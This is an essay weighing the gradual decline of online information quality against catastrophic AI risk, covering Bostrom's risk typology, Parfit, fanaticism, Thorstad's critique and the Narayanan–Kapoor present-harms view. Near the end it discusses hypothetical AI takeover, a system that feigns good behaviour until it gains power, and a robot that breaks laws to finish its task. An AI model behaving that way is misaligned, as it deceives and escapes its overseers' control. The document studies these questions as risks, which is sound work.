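# Is the gradual loss of information quality online a lesser harm than catastrophic AI risk?

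## What is being ranked, and what "severity" means

Artificial intelligence can do damage slowly or suddenly. The web could become a little less reliable every year, as cheap machine-written pages crowd the search results and fewer readers can tell where a claim came from. An AI system, or a group of people using one, could also kill millions in a single disaster. Some researchers and officials rank the slow decline far below the disaster, some put it alongside, and some count it among the possible causes of such a disaster.

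Part of this disagreement concerns facts, such as how far the web has declined and whether anyone can undo the damage, but a good deal of it comes from wording. The usual question is whether the loss of information quality is a lesser harm than catastrophic AI risk. This compares a harm, which is an outcome, with a risk, which is the chance of one. The European Union's AI Act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Two people who compare a decline already under way with the possibility of mass death can easily disagree without noticing that they have answered different questions.

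### Information degradation

Information degradation is a gradual fall in how accurate, varied, traceable and easy to find online information is, whether or not anyone intends it. Many governments say they want roughly the opposite. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024), a policy standard from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes a healthy information environment as one that promotes access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and plural sources. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "ecosystem integrity" for an information environment that stays diverse, open to inspection and resistant to decay through synthetic content.

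Accuracy is the most familiar part of information quality. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that researchers have described in earlier work, gives the example of a language model (a program that generates text) harming someone by misleading them about a medical drug. The repository files such cases under "false or misleading information" and has a separate heading for pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality. This second heading covers effects that no single false sentence produces, such as different groups forming different ideas of what is true because their feeds are personalised. Fact-checking individual web pages would catch the bad drug advice but miss many of these effects.

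Kasneci and Kasneci describe one way that content can lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, rare material drops out, and the output drifts towards the average. How bad this gets, and how soon, depends on whether developers keep access to fresh human-written data. Variety can shrink even if none of the text is false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, describes the abundance of AI-generated content among those pages as troubling, but acknowledges that such content is not necessarily low quality. The share of machine-written pages on the web is therefore, on its own, a weak measure of degradation.

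Traceability is the reader's ability to find out who made a claim and on what basis. It is separate from accuracy, since a reader may be able to trace a false claim but not a true one. Many of the experts surveyed in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) wanted tools that show where content came from and whether a human made it, not AI as an arbiter of truth.

Good pages can become harder to find even when they all stay online. Publishers mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, and *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) explains why the newer pages do more damage than old keyword spam. They read coherently, so they blend in with ordinary results and end up in AI-written answers as if they were authoritative evidence. In bulk, they change which results a search engine ranks highest. Watermarks and other labels on individual documents do not fully solve this, because the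 effect comes from the documents' combined volume.

Disinformation is narrower than information degradation. The OECD defines it as verifiably false, manipulated or misleading content that people knowingly create or share to deceive or do harm, and uses "misinformation" for falsehoods that people pass on unknowingly. Disinformation can speed up information degradation, but degradation can also happen without anyone intending to deceive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites figures from the MIT repository. For false or misleading information, the repository attributes 89% of the risks to AI systems, and 74% of those are unintentional. For pollution of the information ecosystem, it attributes 50% to AI systems and 36% to human actors. These figures count risks that researchers have written about, so they are weak evidence about the mix of content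 online, but they suggest that a ranking limited to propaganda campaigns would leave out much of the subject.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the quiet failures of AI systems also weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught the errors. This bears on the severity of the slow harm, because a society in that position makes more mistakes and gets worse at noticing them. Their paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, so it supports the mechanism as a possibility but doesn't establish how large the effect is. The extreme end of such a process is called knowledge collapse, a state in which people stop producing the shared knowledge that good decisions depend on.

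### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large losses, but there is no agreement on how large. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the causes and likelihood of extinction, says global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. It is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, puts the rough threshold at a threat to the survival of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

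These thresholds differ enough to change the answer. A disaster that kills five million people is a catastrophe by the Delphi study's examples, but the textbook's threshold is 160 times higher. The financial threshold matters even more for the gradual loss of information quality. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of one year's world output, and if bad information cost the world economy that much, the decline of the web would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

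Existential risk is a narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or will lose, drastically and for good, its potential to develop in desirable ways. Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its full technological capability, also meets this definition.

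The definition also does not require the harm to happen quickly. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already included a class of disasters called "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared. A slow harm can thus be existential on Bostrom's terms if it is permanent and drastic enough. The textbook's stricter definition requires the death of everyone, or of so many people that the survivors cannot rebuild society to current standards, so a decline in information quality could meet it only by leading to mass death.

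### Bostrom's grid

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member would suffer. He divided intensity into endurable harms, which people can recover from or cope with, and terminal harms, which kill their targets or cripple them permanently. He gave an example for each of the six combinations of scope and intensity.

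| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The disaster that kills millions is terminal for each of its victims, and if it wipes out a whole people it belongs with genocide. For humanity as a whole it is endurable. Bostrom puts even a world war with conventional weapons in the global endurable cell, because humanity could eventually recover. The slow decline of the web belongs there too, since his examples of global endurable risks include stifling cultural eras such as the "dark ages", even worldwide ones, provided that they pass. For humanity as a whole, then, the 2002 grid puts both harms in the same cell and gives no basis for ranking them.

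Bostrom's 2013 version adds trans-generational scope (humanity for numerous generations) and pan-generational scope (all or almost all future generations), and divides severity more finely into imperceptible, endurable and crushing. Crushing means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. By these definitions, the disaster is crushing but local, because global scope means all or a large part of the human population, and five million people are less than a thousandth of those alive. One year's decline of the web is global and close to imperceptible. Several decades of decline would be endurable, and trans-generational if later generations inherited the result.

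On Bostrom's grid, if two risks are equally probable, the one with wider scope and greater severity is more serious. This rule doesn't rank the AI disaster against the decline in information quality, because the disaster is more severe and the decline is wider in scope. It would rank them if either one became existential. The disaster would have to kill everyone rather than millions, and the decline would have to reduce humanity's prospects drastically and permanently.

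The grid rests on three assumptions about value that Bostrom states openly: lives usually have significant positive value, that value adds up (two similar lives are worth twice as much as one), and it does not depend on when a life takes place. Some philosophers reject aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people in order to compare totals. Bostrom treats these assumptions as a simplification that one could relax. Without them, the grid still sorts harms by type, but a harm to twice as many people is not necessarily twice as bad.

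Critics have also objected to the labels. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk unnecessarily high, which puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom's 2002 paper does say that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or unserious. That answers the charge of callousness, but the label still determines which harms rank highest on the grid. The scope axis also puts space and time on one line, counting people until it reaches everyone alive and generations after that. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, set out to replace the typology.

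### Severity, probability, expected harm and priority

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "severity" only for how badly a population would suffer. Comparing the two harms requires a broader definition: how many people a harm would affect if it happened, how badly, for how long, and whether they could recover. The severity of a sudden AI disaster depends mostly on how many people it would kill, while the severity of a gradual loss of information quality depends more on how long it would last and whether people could recover.

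Even in the wider sense, severity is only about which harm is worse if it happens, not which is likelier. Expected harm combines severity and likelihood by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its loss and adding the results (Σ pᵢLᵢ). Priority is what to work on first, which depends on all of these as well as on what people can change and the resources that would take.

The answers can differ, as in this invented example. Suppose that over the next twenty years the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 5 million people. Suppose that the decline of the web has an 80% chance of staying mild and killing 100,000 people, through bad medical advice and the like, a 15% chance of turning bad and killing 600,000, and a 5% chance of killing no one. The expected harm is 50,000 deaths for the disaster (0.01 × 5,000,000) and 170,000 for the decline (0.80 × 100,000 + 0.15 × 600,000).

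Suppose a foundation could spend a fixed budget on one of two things. Spending it on the web would cut the expected harm from declining information quality by 1%, while spending it on preventing an AI catastrophe would lower the chance of one from 1% to 0.9%.

| Question | Slow decline | Sudden disaster | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (worst outcome supposed) | 600,000 deaths | 5,000,000 deaths | Disaster |
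| Probability of any deaths | 95% | 1% | Decline |
| Expected harm | 170,000 deaths | 50,000 deaths | Decline |
| Priority (expected deaths that the budget prevents) | 1,700 | 5,000 | Disaster |

The order is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If the chance of the disaster were above 3.4%, the disaster would have the larger expected harm as well. If the budget could cut the harm of the decline by 3% instead of 1%, it would prevent 5,100 expected deaths and the web would come first. More than half of the decline's expected harm comes from the 15% branch, so anyone who considers only the most likely outcome will miss most of it. The example also oversimplifies by counting all harm in deaths. Most of the damage from bad information is not death, so a real comparison needs an exchange rate between lives, money and trust, and people disagree about that rate too.

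Writers on risk do not always keep these questions apart. In 2002 Bostrom called a risk more serious, other things equal, if its probability is substantial and human action can significantly change that probability, so his measure of seriousness includes part of the question of priority. The 2013 paper measures seriousness only by scope, severity and probability. The Delphi study asked its experts to rate probability and severity separately, and then their overall concern. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* lists its 13 categories of risk, including "Information" and "Warfare", alphabetically rather than ranking them, because their relative importance may vary with context and over time.

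Ethics also matters, most visibly in setting priorities. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Nick Beckstead asks how much it matters to lower the chance of extinction, compared with the other good things that governments, foundations and individuals could do with their time and resources. Beckstead writes that the answer depends heavily on ethical questions, such as whether it is important that people exist in the future at all. Two people could accept every figure in the table above and still disagree about which harm should take priority.

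### Four positions

The dispute over the slow decline and the sudden disaster has four main positions:

- The loss of information quality is the lesser harm, and belongs well below catastrophe, because societies can live through it and repair it.
- Harms that AI already does to people, bad information among them, should come before disasters that may never happen.
- Slow information loss can lead to catastrophe, either as a risk factor (something that raises the chance of catastrophe without being one itself) or as part of what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a trigger brings collapse.
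- No single ranking of the two is correct, because the order changes with the question, the values behind it and the decision it is meant to serve.

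## The case that loss of information quality is the lesser harm

People who rank the loss of information quality online far below an AI catastrophe usually rely on three premises: the dead cannot recover, extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, and a society with bad information still exists and can try to improve it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, argues in *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation has a chance to solve its other problems as long as it exists, but "if we go extinct, that's it."

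The premise that the dead cannot recover supports the argument less than it seems to, because a patient who dies after following a chatbot's false advice about a drug cannot recover either. The premise distinguishes deaths from other losses, and bad information causes some of those deaths. The argument depends mostly on the other two premises, which philosophers worked out with nuclear war in mind long before anyone worried about machine-written web pages.

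### Parfit's two wars

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit argued that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed that most people think the opposite.

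On a simple count of deaths, most people are right. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only another 80 million. Parfit disagrees because of how much history could still lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could continue that history, but the 100% war would end it.

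Parfit says that two groups with quite different values would accept this. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the loss of future people's happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care most about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the achievements that extinction would prevent, since the greatest ones probably lie in future centuries.

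Parfit's comparison supports a narrower ranking than people sometimes draw from it, because his great gap lies between extinction and everything short of it. A disaster that kills five million people, which is a catastrophe by the Delphi study's examples, is on the same side of the gap as the decline of the web, and so is a war that kills 7.92 billion. His argument therefore supports ranking information degradation as the lesser harm only when the other harm is extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers.

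The argument also depends on the survivors rebuilding. If they never do, a war that kills 99% of people destroys nearly as much of the future as one that kills everyone. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. This lends some support to the premise about repair, since a society that could recover from nuclear war could presumably recover from a decline in the quality of online information. That inference could fail, though, because survivors of a war might still have libraries and the habit of checking claims, while a society in knowledge collapse would have lost that habit.

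People who believe in ideal goods, such as science, have another reason to hesitate before calling the loss of information quality the lesser harm. Science depends on reliable shared knowledge, so a lasting decline in information quality would damage one of the things they value most, even if it killed nobody. They can still rank extinction as worse, because it would end science altogether, but for them the gradual harm is considerably more serious than it would be if only deaths counted.

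### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates the size of the lost future, which Parfit did not do. It starts with a case Bostrom considers conservative, in which humanity never leaves the Earth and never creates conscious software.

1. At least 1 billion people (10⁹) could live on the Earth sustainably, for at least another billion years (10⁹). That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life.
2. At about a hundred years per life, this comes to 10¹⁶ lives.
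3. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, which is one chance in a hundred million.
4. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much therefore saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation.

The result is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's wording at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. By this calculation, preventing all 170,000 expected deaths in the invented example of the declining web would be worth about one six-hundredth as much as the tiny risk reduction in step 3.

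Bostrom then relaxes the conservative assumptions. If minds can run on computers and humanity spreads through space, he estimates at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and still concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The inputs actually give 10³⁰, so the published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. His conclusion is the same with either figure, which suggests how completely the number of future lives dominates the argument.

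Bostrom uses these figures to derive a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He limits the rule to impersonal concern for humanity as a whole and says it is not absolute, because there are other moral ends. If maxipok were followed strictly, though, a cleaner web would be an ordinary good, worth pursuing only after every available reduction in existential risk.

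Bostrom's own paper offers two grounds for exempting information degradation from this treatment. First, Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction, so if the loss of reliable knowledge held humanity back for good, the same 10¹⁶ lives (or the better versions of them) would be at stake there too. The ranking thus depends heavily on whether people can repair the damage. Second, Bostrom argues that even saving a billion lives matters less for those lives than for its effect, good or bad, on total existential risk. By the same reasoning, the most important fact about the web would be whether its decline makes extinction more or less likely, which the calculation doesn't estimate.

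### Who holds the view, and in what words

The best-known statement of the ranking comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. In an interview on 2 May, CNN (2023) asked him whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious as" the idea of AI systems becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

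Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes Hinton's remark as being about ethical risks that are not "existentially serious". This omits his comparison and makes him sound more dismissive than he was. A second transcription of the interview, in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, also includes the comparison. The presenter had not asked about the quality of online information. Kasirzadeh cites the remark as an example of a wider habit of separating existential risks from social ones, and misinformation is only one of the social risks she lists, alongside others such as discrimination and surveillance.

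Hinton addressed information directly three days later, in Bennett and Cuevas's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. Asked to name the risks, he began with fake news on such a scale that "nobody knows what's true anymore", then went on to polarisation and lost jobs before turning to the risk he wanted to discuss, a takeover by superintelligent AI. When the interviewer suggested that talk of takeover distracts from problems like misinformation, Hinton called those "very important concerns" and said people should be working on them too. He concentrated on takeover partly because it threatens every country, so rival governments might cooperate to prevent it. That reason for giving takeover priority would hold even if the two harms were equally severe.

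Hinton also told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", as Fortune (2023) reported, and that the risk was close enough to justify putting a lot of resources into addressing it at once. His position therefore combines claims about how severe the risk is, how likely it is and what governments can change, and someone could accept one while doubting the others.

Others who hold this view build the ranking into their definitions. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum. Under this definition, a slow decline cannot be an existential catastrophe, however bad the total becomes. But the definition does not establish how bad the decline is, and Bostrom's definition does not require a single decisive event.

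### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Bostrom's calculation is powerful because it multiplies a huge number by a very small one. The most discussed objection is that this same reasoning leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, illustrates this with a case called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that is certain to save one life with it or to speculative research with a minute chance of finding a way to run computers indefinitely, which would create an arbitrarily large number of blissful lives. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* explains that anyone who ranks options by expected value must choose the research, because a large enough number of lives makes up for any chance, however small. Most people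 find this hard to accept. If choosing the research is a mistake, then Bostrom's case for preferring a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a billion present lives may be mistaken for the same reason.

Rejecting fanaticism is also difficult. Suppose someone can save a million lives for certain, and is offered a 99% chance of saving a billion instead. Each further swap reduces the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by 1,000. Each swap looks like a good trade, but after 2,000 of them, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion.

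Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive properties. On a reckless theory, every swap in the series is worth making, so we end up with the two-in-a-billion chance. On a timid theory, some swap is not worth making, which can mean turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. On a non-transitive theory, each swap is an improvement but the last gamble is no better than the first, so we must give up the ordinary assumption that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began. People avoid both recklessness and timidity in everyday life. Francis, in *Summary*, observes that it would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark on the strength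 of a lottery ticket. It is hard to find a general rule that gives the sensible answer in both cases.

A popular proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This is a timid theory, because a tiny drop in probability across the threshold makes a prize of any size worthless. It may not help against Bostrom anyway, because a threshold of one in 10³⁰ would exclude neither of his examples. Excluding the first would require a threshold above one in a hundred million.

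Wilkinson defends fanaticism by describing the problems with rejecting it. Its opponents must decline trade-offs that look attractive, and must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or accept an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that no choice affects, including events in ancient Egypt. They may even fail to rank two lotteries the way they already know they would if they learned more. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell have challenged the argument about Egypt, and Wilkinson defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. These arguments are serious, but showing that the alternatives have problems does not establish that fanaticism is true.

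This matters less for AI than it first appears to, because few people who worry about an AI catastrophe think its probability is tiny. Bostrom describes estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among those who have studied it, though he concedes that they rest heavily on subjective judgment. When asked in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton said it was between 1% and 100%. Critics doubt such figures, but a person can take a 10% chance of extinction seriously without being a fanatic.

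The objection applies with more force to individual decisions. A single donation or research project might change the probability of extinction by one part in a hundred million, or not at all. Parfit offers a partial reply elsewhere in his book, where he argues that people can act wrongly by contributing to a large combined effect even if each contribution is imperceptible. In his Harmless Torturers case, no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, yet each acts very wrongly. Similarly, small contributions to safety are worth making as part of a larger effort. But defenders of the web can use the same argument. No single machine-written page perceptibly changes what a society knows, and on Parfit's view that would not excuse the people who publish millions of them.

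### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is far less valuable than its advocates calculate. He grants most of their ethical assumptions, including that the value of future lives can be added together.

His first complaint is that even Bostrom's one chance in a hundred million would require a very large reduction in risk. To save 10¹⁶ lives, humanity must survive for ten million centuries, not just the present one. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach 10⁻⁸, r must fall to about two in a million. Many advocates put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, so every century would have to be around a hundred thousand times safer than this one. People alive today can't do that, though they may be able to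 reduce the risk in their own century.

Preventing an AI catastrophe does not prevent a later pandemic or nuclear war, so the people saved may have few descendants. Thorstad's version of Bostrom's scenario contains about 4 billion expected future lives, instead of 10¹⁶, if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and a hundred billion if it is 1%.

Thorstad's last correction comes from demography. The Earth could support a billion people or more for a very long time, but people may not have enough children to keep the population that high. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion people are born from now on.

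This changes Bostrom's result drastically. If an action lowers the risk in this century only, and the risk is r in every century, its expected benefit is the reduction in risk times the number of lives in one century, divided by r. The table shows the result for the same cut of one millionth of a percentage point, with a billion lives per century as in Bostrom's case, along with two simpler counts for comparison.

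| Lives counted | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 100,000,000 |
| Constant risk of 0.1% per century | 10,000 |
| Constant risk of 1% per century | 1,000 |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 50 |
| 30 billion future births, no later risk | 300 |
| Only the 8 billion people alive today | 80 |

The more dangerous the coming centuries are, the weaker the case becomes, because there are fewer future lives to save. This is odd, since advocates often stress that danger. At a risk of 20% per century, the future adds so little that counting only people alive today gives a slightly larger number.

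Advocates reply that the risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, perhaps because humanity learns to control its technology. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the same small cut would again save about ten million expected lives. The argument then depends almost entirely on whether the drop will come, which Thorstad's paper mostly leaves aside. His demographic figures are also uncertain. He is not very convinced that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline or that technology will make raising children easier, but he invites readers to keep some doubt about projections that run for centuries.

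Thorstad also reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks. In the most favourable of their three models, a $250 billion programme buys a year of life for between $0.13 and $5. If the total risk is 20% per century and only the effect on this century's risk is counted, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, against roughly $100 for the best global health programmes. However, he is comparing it with work such as handing out bed nets against malaria, not with repairs to online information. A lower value for preventing extinction could therefore make malaria work the top priority without moving online information up the ranking.

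### If only people alive today count

A more direct way to reject Bostrom's argument is to deny that merely possible people count morally. Some philosophers hold that there is no moral reason to bring happy people into existence, so extinction is bad because it kills people, not because it prevents others from existing. Others give future people's well-being less weight, or think that present duties, such as making up for past injustice, come first. Thorstad says that the first view may defeat the argument even if the number of possible future people is astronomical, but he doubts that many of the other objections can do so alone.

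Bostrom gives reasons for preventing extinction that do not depend on counting future happiness. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Extinction would also frustrate many strong preferences of living people, and people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These reasons support ranking extinction as the greater harm, but they do not show how much greater it is. The duty to pass on an inheritance would also be a reason not to let the record of human knowledge decay, since knowledge is part of that inheritance.

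Counting only people alive today weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Extinction would kill all 8 billion of them, so a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about 470 times the expected deaths from the declining web in the invented example. On those figures, extinction would have the larger expected harm if its probability were above roughly 0.002%, or one in 47,000. Parfit's gap disappears, though, because a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad for those alive today as one that kills everyone.

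Doubts about aggregation also do little to show that the loss of information quality is the greater harm. Some philosophers deny that small harms to very many people can ever add up to outweigh deaths. That view would undercut Bostrom's sums, but it would also undercut any argument that information loss is worse because it slightly harms billions of people. The deaths that bad information causes would still count, but extinction would cause far more.

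None of these arguments about the future adds weight to the disaster that kills five million people, because humanity would survive it. The importance of future generations therefore doesn't affect how that disaster compares with the decline in the invented example.

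## The case for putting present harms first

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement on the website of her research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already happening. They listed those harms as companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media endangering the information ecosystem, and a few people gathering power.

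The case for putting present harms first rests on four arguments, and the statement makes three of them: people can observe these harms now, they can identify the victims, and they know which remedies to try. The fourth, that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, comes mainly from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University.

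The victims in the statement include immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. The statement calls for laws that make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, require developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold developers accountable for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

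These arguments fit the exploitation of workers better than they fit information degradation. None of the victims just mentioned is a reader who can no longer tell what is true. A moderator with post-traumatic stress can identify the job that caused it, but someone who made a bad decision after years of slightly worse search results usually can't identify a cause. There was also little disagreement about the remedy closest to information quality, because the pause letter recommended watermarks and other ways of showing where content came from, and the reply endorsed them.

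### Normal technology and speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions needed time to adapt. They list harms that are not catastrophic but affect whole societies, including inequality, the decline of the free press and "pollution of the information ecosystem". They write that if AI is normal technology, these harms become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks.

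Much depends on that "if". They call their picture of the future the median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives. Much worse outcomes are still possible, and these also count towards expected harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it, as a speculative risk. By this they mean that we do not know whether its true probability is zero, and that further research could tell us. They put it in the same class as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would not remove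 much of that uncertainty.

Expected harm is the same whether the uncertainty comes from not knowing if a risk exists or from the unpredictability of events. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk of extinction from misalignment is zero, and otherwise thinks it is 5%. The overall chance is 0.5%, which amounts to 40 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. But the source of the uncertainty does affect what to do next. If research can show whether a risk is zero, it is very valuable, and drastic measures may be worth delaying until the results come in, provided they will come in time. Astronomers had seven years before the asteroid YR4 was due. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster progress, rejects both giving speculative risks low priority and the idea that society need not prepare for risks that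 are not yet immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue directly that catastrophic misalignment is unlikely. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a dangerously literal machine should fail long before it has much power. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A clever system might instead behave well until it has power, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and say developers can use AI to help detect it. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether that would work on a system much cleverer than its examiners. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of such a system is incoherent.

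Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work is harder to cite in support of putting present harms first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they said they were shifting their attention from present-day harms to the medium-term future. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them. Their December 2024 essay on 78 election deepfakes, which their *At a glance* lists among their most important pieces, is subtitled "Technology Isn't the Problem—or the Solution". So they doubt that AI is to blame for one of the best-known information harms, though they expect it to pollute the information ecosystem more broadly.

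### Why they distrust the probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from their newsletter, argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. There are no past events similar to human extinction caused by AI, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't help predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids, since they can estimate from thousands of small impacts how often larger ones should happen, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.

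That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament where participants tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them at 12% or above and a quarter at 0.25% or below. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, had a median of 0.38%, and the lowest quarter of their estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph of the results.

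Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't settle questions about rare events by trusting whoever has the better track record.

1. One forecaster always knows and states the true probability of an event. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a chance of one in a million.
2. Their forecasts differ for only about one event in a hundred, and even then the difference in their scores is tiny.
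3. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead.
4. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger by a factor of ten thousand without anyone being able to tell from the scores. But the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes guessing too low, with an infinitely bad score for anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who already believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with groups that worry about extinction.

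The argument about scoring is convincing, but while it shows that the estimates could be far too high, it does not establish that they are. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts as a way to track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of progress, and a good record on those does not show whether someone exaggerates unlikely dangers.

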